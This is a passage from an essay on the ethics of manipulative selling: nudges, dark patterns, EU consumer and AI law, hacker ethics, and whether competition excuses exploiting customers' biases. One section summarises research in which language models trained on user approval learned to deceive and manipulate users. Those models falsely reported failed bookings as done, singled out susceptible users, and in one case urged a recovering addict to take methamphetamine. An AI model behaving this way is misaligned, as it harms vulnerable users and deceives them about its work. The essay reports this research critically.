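A nudge and a sales technique can use the same bias. An employer that enrols its staff in a pension unless they opt out relies on inertia, and so does a video service that renews subscriptions silently. But an employee who forgets about her pension still owns the savings, while the video service keeps the money of a member who forgets about it. A nudge is supposed to serve the chooser's own aims and leave her an easy way out. A seller may hope that the customer benefits, but he gets paid whether or not she does. He can also nudge her, for example by sending a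 reminder on the 28th day.

Official nudges don't always help the person nudged. In one of Sunstein's test cases, a city makes clean energy the default to reduce pollution, and lets customers opt out to save money. A household that does nothing pays more so that everyone has cleaner air. The city may well be justified, but it can't say it is only helping the household do what the household wanted.

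Sellers, like defenders of nudges, can say that every choice must be framed somehow. The video service has to state its price in some form, and "$7.50 a month, billed yearly" sounds cheaper than "$90 a year".

The example of the man who deliberately bumped his rival off a crowded train has already shown that this defence is incomplete, but it doesn't show that every deliberate influence is wrong. A passenger might lean on his neighbours on purpose to make room for a pushchair. We have to look at what a person was trying to do and whether he had a gentler way to do it.

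The framing defence is therefore strongest where no neutral option exists. A surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first, though she can give both. The service could print "$90 a year ($7.50 a month)" at no cost. It had to write something on the refusal button, but it could have written "No thanks" instead of the words about letting film-makers down.

### What the law forbids

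Courts have long tolerated sales exaggeration, which American lawyers call puffery. Learned Hand, the judge who ruled against Evelyn Gregory's tax scheme, explained why in *Vulcan Metals v Simmons* (1918), a case about vacuum cleaners: "There are some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously." He counted praise for the machines as such talk, but not the claim that nobody had yet put them on the market, because a buyer could reasonably rely on that as a fact.

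By this standard, the slogan "The best night in on Earth" is lawful and the false countdown is not. A common objection is that companies would be unlikely to pay for talk that affected nobody. Companies might answer that a slogan can make people remember a name without making them believe anything.

The European Union's main rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under the directive, a commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, whom EU law takes to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Misleading and aggressive practices are also unfair, and a blacklist names some that are always unfair. The directive expressly allows, however, the common practice of exaggerating in ways that people are not meant to take literally.

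That blacklist bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush people into deciding. It also bans them from telling a consumer outright that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger if she doesn't buy. The second ban applies even if the claim is true, so here EU law is stricter than Cialdini. The video service's button only hints at something like this. The European Commission's 2021 guidance suggests that making people feel guilty for refusing could be an aggressive practice, but it doesn't clearly ban it.

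In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. The case concerned Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered insurance alongside its loans. The court did not consider it unfair in all circumstances to offer the two together, so a trader doesn't break the law merely by doing business with people who have biases.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If the video service used AI to choose whichever refusal button would make each visitor feel guiltiest, the ban would probably not apply, because a wasted $90 is unlikely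 to count as significant harm. Goodwin's *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play* notes that tools such as chatbots and customer service assistants face minimal obligations under the Act unless they engage in explicitly manipulative practices.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the directive's general rule and blacklist. It would also ban traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An existing EU ban with similar wording covers only online platforms and excludes practices the directive already governs.

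A new annex would ban ten designs outright. They include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), as well as fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the list. Existing law often forbids these designs already, but regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the designs have spread in the meantime.

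As Stanciuc explains, the video service could no longer turn a free trial into a paid plan unless the customer actively accepted it, and it would have to send renewal reminders. It is less certain whether the service could keep its refusal button. Unless the button falls under one of the ten banned designs, a court would have to decide whether it "manipulates" Marta, and would face the same disagreements that arise with the tests.

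Estimates of how common manipulative design is also depend on where people draw the line. According to Commission figures reported in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026), more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative marketing tactics, which cost consumers €10.3 billion a year. That is more than seven times the share Arunesh Mathur and his co-authors found. The samples were different, but a gap that wide probably also reflects different ideas of what counts as manipulative.

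One dispute is about who needs protection. Under the proposal, a consumer can be vulnerable because of disability, age, credulity or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair her judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the inclusion of personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses how ordinary these can be, such as exhaustion or loneliness. But the tiredness of a woman choosing a film subscription at midnight would probably not count as grave enough. The consumer organisation BEUC had instead recommended, in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), redefining the average consumer to reflect the fact that anyone may be vulnerable online.

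Another dispute is about defaults. Companies would have to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models. In Ströbele Romero (2026), *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak predicts that the off switch will become another silly cookie banner. Her worry fits the research on inertia, since many people who would like to scroll less will never look for the switch. The digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that many adults enjoy some of these features, such as daily streaks in language apps.

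As of early December 2026, the act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not taken a position when the Commission published it. If they adopt it, the rules will apply to traders one year after it enters into force, and fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein would like the law to recognise a right not to be manipulated. He compares manipulation to theft. Liars and deceivers, he writes, often try to take people's money, time or votes without their consent, and he thinks some manipulators do the same. One of his examples is a beach hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night without mentioning another $90 in compulsory fees.

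A right against all manipulation would be hard to enforce. A judge who used the definition in Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) would have to decide whether a message "sufficiently" engaged people's capacity for reflective choice. One of Sunstein's test cases is a father who urges his adult son to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising him and that he may not live much longer. Some people would call that manipulative, but hardly anyone wants a court to hear the case. Sunstein has suggested that lawmakers begin by prohibiting particular practices and say openly that they are prohibiting manipulation, not only fraud.

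The comparison with theft works well for the false countdown, because Marta agreed to pay for an offer that was about to end, and no such offer existed. It works less well for the guilt-inducing button, because if she buys to avoid feeling mean, she still knows what she is paying and what she will get. It's hard to say the service took her money without consent. Silent renewal is closer to theft than the button is, at least for a member who never understood that the free month would lead to a charge.

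## Whether hacking for money is worse than hacking for fun

Many people find mischief for fun more forgivable than mischief for profit, and the programmers who first used "hack" to mean a clever trick often felt this too. The false countdown that Marta saw came from a company that wanted her $90. If a friend had built the same page as a joke and admitted it a minute later, she might have laughed.

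### The hacker tradition

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, defines hacking in *On Hacking* as "exploring the limits of what is possible, in a spirit of playful cleverness". He gives the example of a lunch in Korea in 2000, when a waitress put six chopsticks in front of him. He worked out how to hold three in each hand and picked up some food with one set. Two chopsticks work far better, but he wasn't trying to be useful. Bruce Schneier uses the word differently. In his sense, a tax shelter is a hack even if the accountant who sets it up takes no pleasure in it, and the chopstick trick isn't one because it doesn't subvert anyone's rules.

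Steven Levy's *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984) describes the students who gathered around an early computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s. Levy lists six unwritten beliefs they shared. They thought that everyone should have unlimited access to computers, that information should be free, and that people should mistrust authority. They also thought that a hacker's standing should depend only on how well he hacks, that people can create beauty on a computer, and that computers can improve lives. One student, Bob Wagner, spent months writing 3,000 lines of code to make an enormously expensive machine work as a desk calculator. He did his homework on it, and his professor gave him zero for using a computer.

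None of the six beliefs is about profit. The students despised IBM, but mainly for its bureaucracy, its smugness and the ropes that kept people away from its machines. But anyone who thinks information should be free will eventually quarrel with people who sell it. Stallman's quarrel came in the early 1980s, when a company founded to sell computers designed at his MIT laboratory hired away many of the laboratory's programmers. Stallman (1983) tells that story in *The Road to GNU*, under the headings "The Lab Betrayed" and "War Breaks Out".

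Even so, the hacks Stallman enjoys include profitable ones. One restaurant owner ordered his own pizzas through DoorDash, a delivery company, and made money from it on each one. Stallman is less enthusiastic about people who exploit airline-mile schemes to fly constantly without paying. He admires their cleverness but comments that "once should be enough," because he finds it pointless and wasteful to repeat the trick every day.

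The *hacker ethic* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, records some hackers' belief that it is acceptable to break into a computer system "for fun and exploration" as long as they don't steal, vandalise or breach confidentiality. Others compare this to burglary. Hackers who accept such break-ins consider it good manners to tell the system's operator afterwards how they got in and how to close the hole.

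Many companies now pay for that courtesy through bug bounties. A company states which systems outsiders may test and what they must leave alone, then pays anyone who reports a serious flaw. Suppose Priya finds a flaw that exposes 40,000 customers' addresses and reports it for $5,000. Owen gets into the same system uninvited, reads some of the addresses for amusement and tells nobody. Priya did it for the money, but hardly anyone would think that Owen behaved better, because she had permission and her report made the customers safer.

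### Whether the motive makes the act wrong

People who say hacking for profit is worse may mean that the motive itself makes an act wrong, or that people who act for money tend to do more harm. Priya's case is a problem for the first claim, though one could reply that a good result outweighs her motive.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a more general reason to doubt that hacking for money is worse in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000). He considers someone who breaks a promise for personal gain. Suppose Leo has promised to lend a friend his van on Saturday, and a stranger offers him $200 for it. If Leo asks why he shouldn't take the money, the natural answer is that he promised. It would be odd to answer that he would be acting for his own benefit. His greed helps explain why he decided badly, but the decision is wrong because it breaks his promise.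 His friend would have the same complaint if Leo had broken it out of laziness.

*Moral Dimensions* (Scanlon, 2008) separates the permissibility of an act from its meaning, which is what a person's willingness to act for a certain reason signifies to other people. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) explains the idea with the example of a gangster who usually eats for free but pays for one meal just to show off. He is right to pay, but his paying shows the restaurant owner no respect.

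On this view, the video service's members have a complaint about the charge and the missing reminder, and the managers' greed adds nothing to it. The engineer who set up silent renewal as a prank may be more likeable, but members would have the same complaint against him.

Scanlon does allow motives to matter indirectly. If someone pretends to care about a rich relative's health to get into her will, he wrongs her by misleading her about his reasons. Commerce has many similar cases. A website that ranks mattresses by the commission it earns, while posing as an impartial guide, wrongs readers who trust it. The site could avoid wronging them by disclosing the commission, without giving up the money.

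Lillehammer objects that some acts can't be separated from the reasons for them. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent contest and the judges threw you out in the first round. The story is true and would have come out anyway, but I tell it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks you could reasonably say that my reason made it wrong. Scanlon might answer that I took advantage of your vulnerability, which is wrong whatever the reason. Lillehammer replies that once we know it was an act of humiliation, we don't need a deeper explanation of why it was wrong.

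I find this convincing about humiliation, but it doesn't support the case against profit. Charging for a subscription is the same act whether the managers do it for money or out of boredom. If any motive is part of the wrong here, it is the wish to enjoy somebody's embarrassment, which is far more common among pranksters than among subscription managers.

Scanlon's promise example is also weak because breaking the promise is already wrong, so the example can't show whether a bad motive could make an innocent act wrong. Liao (2012) makes a similar but broader objection in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, arguing that the best-known cases of people acting permissibly with bad intentions contain confounding factors that philosophers have overlooked.

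Steven Sverdlik's book *Motive and Rightness* offers cleaner examples of a motive making an act wrong. Refusing to shake someone's hand is usually permissible, but it seems wrong if the reason is racism. Sverdlik suggests that a desire for money might likewise make otherwise permissible sex wrong. In a review also titled *Motive and Rightness*, Pendergraft accepts that motives can matter but finds the money example puzzling. Racism is a bad motive, whereas wanting money seems neutral, and it is hard to see how a neutral motive could make a neutral act wrong. Most nurses would quit if the hospital stopped paying them, and nobody thinks worse of their nursing for that.

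Sverdlik's own theory is that motives matter because they affect how people act and how others respond, so the argument then depends on the second claim.

### What people do when there is money in it

Profit gives people a reason to keep using a trick after the fun would have worn off, and to use it on more people. Someone who swaps the salt and sugar in a café has had his fun by lunchtime. But a company that finds a cancellation page on which 2% of members give up has a reason to show it to everyone who tries to leave. If a million members paying $10 a month try to leave, the company keeps 20,000 of them and takes in an extra $200,000 a month.

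People who hack for money also have a reason to keep it secret. Someone who lives off a loophole wants it to stay open, so he tells as few people as possible. Pranksters, by contrast, want their work to be discovered. MIT's pranksters put objects on top of the university's great dome so that everybody would see them, and the MIT Museum now displays photographs of the best pranks.

Hacking for money also favors easier victims. Hackers admire difficulty, which is why Stallman was proud of the chopsticks. But a business earns the same $10 from any customer it catches, and the easy ones cost less to catch. Swindlers go back to earlier victims for the same reason.

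Some profit-seekers resist these tendencies, if only to keep their customers, whereas somebody who breaks windows for fun has no customers to lose. People who are in it for the money are also easier to stop. If a court makes the video service refund every unwanted renewal, the service no longer profits from silent renewal, but removing the profit wouldn't deter a vandal who acts for fun.

US computer-crime law allows heavier punishment for hacking done for financial gain. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it normally faces up to a year in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to five years if she did it for "commercial advantage or private financial gain". The same maximum applies if she meant to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information is worth more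 than $5,000.

Owen's intrusion would be a crime even though he wanted nothing from it, so the motive affects only the sentence. Lawmakers could have had either claim in mind, but the other two triggers suggest that they were mostly worried about harm. Under the same statute, anyone who deliberately damages computers faces up to ten years in prison if the damage injures someone, threatens public safety or causes at least $5,000 in losses, whether she did it for money or for fun.

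### Whether people judge profit too harshly

If money matters mainly through what it leads people to do, then people should object less when a profitable act does no harm. In *Tainted nudge*, Alempaki, Isoni and Read (2023) tested something close to this. They had 312 British adults read about an invented university that changed the default evening meal in its halls, expecting most students to accept the default. In one version the university chose healthier meals out of concern for the students, and in another it chose cheaper ones to pay its senior administrators more. The researchers told participants that the cheaper meals were just as tasty and nutritious as before and that students paid the same price.

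Participants rated the money-saving change as much less moral than the first version, by about 1.3 standard deviations. That comparison isn't quite fair, because only the first version improved anybody's diet. A third version kept the benefit to students the same as in the first. The university again acted out of concern for students' health, but the healthier meals also turned out to be cheaper, and the administrators got their raise. Participants rated this change as less moral than the first by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and as more moral than the change made only for money by a similar margin.

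In another experiment, with 205 people, the university changed its meals to save money but falsely claimed to be acting for the students' health. The new meals happened to be healthier. Participants rated this as no more moral than openly saving money, so the lie seems to have lost the university any credit for the better food.

People sometimes go further and prefer plain selfishness to a mixture of selfishness and altruism, which Newman and Cain (2014) call the tainted-altruism effect. In one of their studies, a man volunteered somewhere to get closer to a woman who worked there. Participants thought him less moral if he volunteered at a homeless shelter than at a coffee shop, even though his work at the shelter presumably helped homeless people. Scanlon's distinction makes this less strange, because participants were judging the man, and pretending to care about homeless people reflects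 worse on him than pretending to care about a coffee shop.

Attitudes to business in general are harder to defend this way. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) reports seven studies in which Americans tended to see profit as necessarily in conflict with the good of society. They thought a hypothetical organisation did more harm when it was labelled "for-profit" instead of "non-profit". According to the Rotterdam School of Management, the more profit people thought a large company made, the more harmful they believed it to be. Participants' views softened when the researchers carefully prompted them to think about long-run incentives, such as a firm's need to keep its customers satisfied.

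Some of the anger at the video service may therefore come from prejudice against companies that make money. But the students in the first experiment lost nothing, whereas forgetful members lose $10 a month.

### Magicians, pranksters and *The Real Hustle*

Magicians exploit weaknesses in attention and judgement more skilfully than most companies do. In a "force", a magician seems to offer a free choice of card while steering the spectator to a particular one. Jay Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Influencing Choice Without Awareness*, had a magician flip through a deck and ask people to pick a card. They chose the card he wanted 98% of the time, and only 9% noticed his influence.

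A magician who secretly steers a spectator to a particular card does nothing wrong by charging for it, because his audience came to be fooled. Someone who used the same technique to win bets in a pub would be cheating, and a medium who used it to convince a widow that her husband was choosing the cards would wrong her even if he charged nothing.

A prankster can't use this defence, because a prank doesn't work well if the victim has agreed to it in advance. At MIT, a group of square dancers noticed that their caller said "damn it" when he made a mistake. They secretly decided that the words meant "change places with your corner", and from then on they puzzled him by doing so whenever he swore. He hadn't agreed to this, but the joke seems harmless because he lost nothing, he knew the people involved, and they could reasonably expect him to laugh when he found out. It would seem less harmless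 if he had been a nervous beginner whose job depended on the evening.

The BBC television programme *The Real Hustle*, from which Stajano and Wilson drew their seven scam principles, is a harder case. Its presenters ran real scams on members of the public in front of hidden cameras, then explained the scam, gave the money back and asked for consent to show the footage.

Returning the money removed the financial loss, but the fake policeman's victim had still believed he was in trouble, and consent came too late to excuse that. A victim who refused could keep himself off television, but he couldn't undo the trick. Someone who has just learned that he was fooled may also find it awkward to object in front of a film crew. Amusement alone would be a poor reason to frighten a stranger, so the programme's best excuse is probably that it warned viewers about scams that criminals were already using,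 and that a staged demonstration with willing actors would have taught them less.

If the video service copied the programme, it would write at the end of each month to members who had watched nothing, tell them it had charged them, return the $10 and ask whether they wanted to stay. This would remove most of the objection to silent renewal. The managers would earn less, but they could be just as greedy as before.

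Someone acting for fun can wrong people without costing them any money. Scanlon imagines a man pouring out his troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic but finds him ludicrous and plans to put him in a comic novel. Even if the friend never writes it, he has let the man confide in him on a false understanding. Russian pranksters did something similar to Elton John when they telephoned him pretending to be President Putin. The prank worked because he cared about gay rights and had said publicly that he wanted to discuss them with Putin.

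The MIT students wronged people too. When their model railway club needed parts, some members waited until dark and took them from the university's storerooms. They were scrupulously honest in other ways but didn't see this as stealing, which Levy calls "a willful blindness". Another student, Bob Saunders, used to say no when his wife asked, "Would you like to help me bring in the groceries?" She carried them in alone several times before she lost her temper. He explained that of course he wouldn't like to help, and that she should have asked whether he would help.

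Stallman concedes that "cleverness and playfulness do not guarantee that one can do no wrong". One of the hacks he lists protested against an unjust law by getting other people jailed, and he thinks that was wrong.

### Exploitation that nobody intended

In the cases so far, somebody wanted either money or fun from the victim's mistake, but software can now find and use people's biases without anyone planning it. Suppose the video service lets a program vary the colours and wording of its cancellation page, try 40 versions on different members and keep the one that loses the fewest members. That version has a pale grey "Cancel" button that many people overlook. No designer intended this, and the managers see only that revenue rose by 3%.

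Whether the grey button is manipulative depends on whether manipulation requires an intention. On Sher's criteria it does, so the button isn't manipulative. One could support this by pointing to orchids that attract male wasps by resembling female ones. The flower benefits from the wasp's mistake, but nobody accuses it of manipulation. On Klenk's view, the managers' carelessness is enough to make the button manipulative.

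Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, take a position between these. They call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly, which avoids the question of whether software can intend anything. Under this definition, calling a page manipulative may describe its design without accusing anyone, so a member who wants an apology would still have to identify the person responsible.

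The problem is more acute with systems that learn from their users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as booking travel and talking about personal problems. Without being told to, the models learned to manipulate users because manipulation earned better ratings. Some told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In one conversation, a model encouraged a user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine.

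Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly towards the rest. A swindler looks for weak targets because he wants their money, but the models learned to find them through ordinary training, without anyone intending it. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler. The experiment shows how this behaviour can arise, but not how often it would with real people, who may be harder to win over than simulated users or may complain sooner.

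The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their makers can't fully predict or control them. It would then be unfair to blame the makers and pointless to blame the machine. This is persuasive about the first member who misses the grey button, but much less so six months later, when complaints about cancelling have doubled and the managers still haven't looked at the page. They chose revenue as the program's only measure, they can read the complaints, and they can change the button in an afternoon. Once they learn why the page works, they are keeping it as deliberately as if they had designed it themselves.

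A company that trains a chatbot on its users' approval has less excuse than the managers had at the beginning, because researchers have already described what can go wrong. Checking how the chatbot treats a typical user would not be enough, since a typical user in the experiment with the 2% would have noticed nothing wrong.

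## Whether competition excuses exploiting customers' biases

A manager who knows why the grey "Cancel" button works might still say she can't afford to change it. If every rival video service uses one, the rivals have extra money to spend on films and lower prices. A service that stops using it has less to spend, and it loses customers until it brings the button back or closes. This argument doesn't rely on Albert Carr's claim that business is a game, which he used to defend bluffing. The manager can agree that the button is a nasty trick and still say that giving it up would only send her customers to a service that uses it.

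The legal scholars Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, gave an early account of the competitive pressure behind this defence. A manufacturer of dangerous products sells more if customers underestimate the risk of injury, and the customers bear the cost of that mistake. Hanson and Kysar therefore saw manipulating people's sense of risk as a way for a manufacturer to make others pay its costs, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. They thought the cigarette industry had depended on such manipulation more than any other.

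Companies can exploit customers' biases without knowing any psychology. If one of ten cigarette brands happens to have a packet that makes smoking look healthy, that brand grows and the others copy it. *When Companies "Play Games" With Prices* (2010) describes a restaurant that puts an expensive dish on its menu because it expects to sell it. Nobody orders the dish, but it makes everything else look cheap. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), Calo credits Hanson and Kysar with coining "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit customers' cognitive limits, though he says the idea has had only a modest effect on consumer law.

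George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued more broadly in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that if people have a weakness that would bring in more than the usual profit, someone will take advantage of it. They called this "phishing", after the email fraud, and called the people who fall for it "phools". One of their examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells very sweet cinnamon rolls. They argued that if its founders had not thought of it, somebody else would have opened something similar. Shiller told ProMarket's *Robert J. Shiller on Competition and Phishing* that competition makes such trickery worse. Washington Monthly's *The Invisible Scam* (2015) points out that the book is a warning about market pressure, not an attack on unscrupulous people. *Phorced to phish* sums up the logic as "you phish to survive", and a company could easily turn the book's warning into an excuse.

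Other economists think the two exaggerate the pressure. Arnold Kling, reviewing the book in Econlib's *Phools and Their Money*, replied that if they were right, it would be smartest to buy nothing. He thinks competition, cultural norms and regulation keep trickery in check in many markets. Donald Boudreaux, in FEE's *Does Cinnabon Prove We're Phools?* (2015), complained that they overlooked entrepreneurs, who can also profit by helping people get what they really want. For example, someone could sell an app that finds and cancels forgotten subscriptions. But in some markets nobody can make money by showing customers their mistake.

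### The cheap printer and the expensive ink

Gabaix and Laibson explained how this can happen in their 2006 paper *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. One of their main examples was the inkjet printer. Owners spent about ten times as much on ink over a printer's life as on the printer itself, yet only 3% of owners in one survey said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website, finding that cost from a printer's home page took more clicks than finding any other information about the printer.

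Suppose a printer costs $100 to make and its ink costs $20 to supply. Companies sell the ink for $80, a profit of $60. Half of their customers don't think about ink when they choose a printer, and later they pay the $80. The other half know about the trick and buy ink elsewhere, which costs them $30 including the value of their trouble. The companies therefore make an average of $30 per customer on ink. Because they compete by advertising cheap printers, the price of a printer falls to $70, where the profit on ink just covers the $30 loss on the printer.

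An honest company has no ink profit with which to subsidize its printers, so it has to charge $100 for the printer and $20 for the ink.

| Customer | Printer | Ink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware, buying from a company that hides the ink price | $70 | $80 | $150 |
| Informed, buying the same printer | $70 | $30 | $100 |
| Anyone buying from the honest company | $100 | $20 | $120 |

The honest company might advertise, "Before you buy our rival's printer, ask what the ink costs." An unaware customer who was about to spend $150 learns from this that she could save $30 by switching to the honest company. But she could save $50 by buying the rival's printer and getting her ink elsewhere, so she does that. The advertisement has helped her and cost the rival $60 of ink profit, but the honest company has gained no sale. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Neither company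 has any reason to tell her, even if advertising is free.

They also give examples from finance. A fund manager who explained that picking shares seldom works would send customers to cheap index funds, which earn companies very little. At the time, the bank Chase offered 0% interest on debts that people moved to its credit card, but it used their repayments to clear the 0% debt first, so new purchases kept accruing interest. Customers who understood this moved a debt to the card and never used it to buy anything.

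In the printer market, unaware customers subsidise informed ones. An unaware customer pays $30 more than they would if every company were honest, and an informed customer pays $20 less. The remaining $10 goes on the informed customer's search for cheaper ink.

The companies make no unusual profit from this. For every two printers they sell, they lose $60 on the printers and make $60 on one customer's ink. The unaware customer still pays $50 more than the aware one, so a company's low profits are no evidence that it treats its customers fairly.

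The subsidy also makes Ana look a little worse. Her defence was that her free months hurt only the company, which should have drafted its offer more carefully. If video services compete as hard as the printer companies, forgetful members may be paying for the free months that attract people like her. She didn't make anyone forget, and those members wouldn't get their money back if she stopped, but she could no longer say that only the company loses.

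### What the model depends on

The trick survives only if enough customers overlook the ink. If only one in ten did, the average ink profit would be $6 and a printer would cost $94. Informed customers would then pay $124 in total, and the honest company would win them over at $120. With these numbers, more than one customer in six has to overlook the ink.

Companies can keep prices hidden only if customers also miss the obvious conclusion that a hidden price is probably high. Someone who doesn't know the price of ink can still reason that a company would advertise it if it were low. If everyone reasoned this way, hiding the price would put customers off, and companies would publish it.

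Some customers subsidise others only if the extra cost is avoidable. If nobody could buy ink elsewhere, companies would make $60 on ink from every customer, and competition would cut the printer's price to $40. Everyone would pay $120 in total, the same as at the honest company, and nobody would subsidise anyone. Buyers would still choose with the wrong price in mind, as StubHub's customers did when it showed its compulsory fees late.

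Gabaix and Laibson also assume that companies can't tell unaware customers from informed ones. Martin's *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* describes how companies now search people's data for signs of money trouble, illness or addiction. If one printer company could identify the unaware customers, it could offer them the printer for $69 and make $29 on each. Its rivals would be left with the informed customers and lose $30 on each. If every company could do this, they would compete for the unaware customers too, and the subsidy would disappear.

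Finally, competition can excuse exploiting a bias only if doing so is profitable. The economists Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff have suggested that some companies charge high prices for extras because they are short-sighted, and would earn more from a reputation for fair prices. The European newspaper's automatic renewals fit that suggestion, since they reduced its number of subscribers over 20 months. A manager there who said that competition forced her to renew subscriptions automatically would have been wrong about her market.

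### What competition is for

Joseph Heath's reply to the defence begins with the reason for allowing competition. Setting out to take away a neighbour's living would ordinarily be unkind, but people accept it when a baker undercuts the shop across the road, because price competition gives everyone cheaper bread. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Heath argues that this justifies only the tactics that make markets work well, so companies may compete on price and quality but should not profit from market failures such as pollution or customers' ignorance, even where the law lets them.

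On this view, hiding the price of ink is wrong. Customers who compare printers by the wrong price buy from the company whose offer looks cheapest, though another company's printer may cost less to use. A woman for whom home printing is worth $130 should buy from the honest company at $120, but she buys at what looks like $70 and ends up paying $150. Some customers will also buy a printer they would have done without had they known the full price.

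It is less clear that Heath's principle explains the unaware customer's complaint. Suppose informed customers could get their ink elsewhere for $20 with no trouble. They would pay $90 in total and the unaware would pay $150, an average of $120. If everyone would have bought a printer anyway, nothing is wasted and the market is as efficient as an honest one. Yet the unaware customer pays $60 more than an informed one for the same things because a company counted on her not noticing. She would be unlikely to withdraw her complaint if she learned that the market was efficient. Heath could rightly reply that real markets are never this efficient, but the customer's objection doesn't depend on their inefficiency.

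Efficiency is also hard to apply when people don't know what they want. *Disengaging liberalism from rationality* points out that satisfying people's preferences can't serve as a standard if they have no consistent preferences. The printer buyer wants to print cheaply, so it is easy to say what serves her. But a man who says goodbye to a companion app and then stays to hear its "one more thing" wants both to leave and to hear it. Nobody can clearly judge the app by Heath's principle without first deciding which wish counts.

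Opponents of regulation worry that almost anything could be called a market failure. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Hidden Premise* argues that critics of digital platforms take a real phenomenon, relabel it as a market failure and then propose remedies that go well beyond the evidence, with no principle for where to stop. That is a fair warning about vague charges such as "cognitive exploitation". The charge against the printer companies is more specific, because we can identify which fact they hide, which customers overlook it and what it costs them.

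### Whether critics mistake poorer people's choices for errors

Anyone who says that a customer has made a mistake needs some way to know that it is one. Sarah Skwire objected that Akerlof and Shiller judged poorer people's choices by their own. A critic at Mises Wire similarly asked how the two economists could know what consumers really want.

Econlib's *Buying Boots*, also by Skwire, discusses a passage from a Terry Pratchett novel that shows how such a misjudgement could happen. Sam Vimes, who patrols a city at night, earns $38 a month. Good boots cost $50 and last ten years. He buys $10 boots that last a season or two, so over ten years he would spend $100 and still have wet feet. An observer might call this short-sighted, but Vimes has done the sums. He lacks savings, and it isn't clear that he could borrow safely from anyone in his city.

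Real customers make similar choices. People who rent furniture or appliances until they own them typically pay two to four times the shop price. In *Demand for Rent-to-own Contracts*, Zikmund-Fisher and Parker studied several groups of low-income people and concluded that such contracts seem to help them cope with sudden changes in income and expenses. The contracts also seem to help people manage their tendency to favour the present, which suggests that some customers are aware of it and plan around it. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Poverty Brings Costs into Focus* (2015), some research finds that people with less money think more clearly about costs and trade-offs.

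Skwire's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers a mistake from a high price alone. A better test is whether people would make the same choice if they knew the facts. Cass Sunstein's *Come on, man* describes, without fully endorsing, an approach that defers to the choices people make when they are well informed and least likely to be biased. Vimes passes this test, because he knows what his boots cost him and has no better option. The unaware printer buyer would probably fail it, since she could save $50 if somebody told her about the ink. If she heard the price and paid it anyway, a critic should accept her choice.

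Saying that people are biased doesn't single out the poor either. In an essay republished by Evonomics, the writer James Kwak noted that most of the experiments behind behavioural economics used students at prestigious universities. *A Behavioral-Economics View of Poverty* suggests that poor people have much the same weaknesses as everyone else but less room for error. Forgetting about a $10 subscription for eleven months would annoy a surgeon, but it could make a cleaner fall behind on her rent.

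Poorer customers may also have less time to look for the trick. Herzog (2024) argues in *You're Free to Choose, But do You have Time to Choose?* that markets require people to learn a lot before they buy, and that women, non-white people and working-class people tend to have fewer opportunities to learn it. If she is right, the customers who subsidise the rest may often be those who can least afford it. A critic who respects poorer people's decisions, as Skwire does, has good reason to want them to see the price of ink before they decide.

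### Individual blame and common rules

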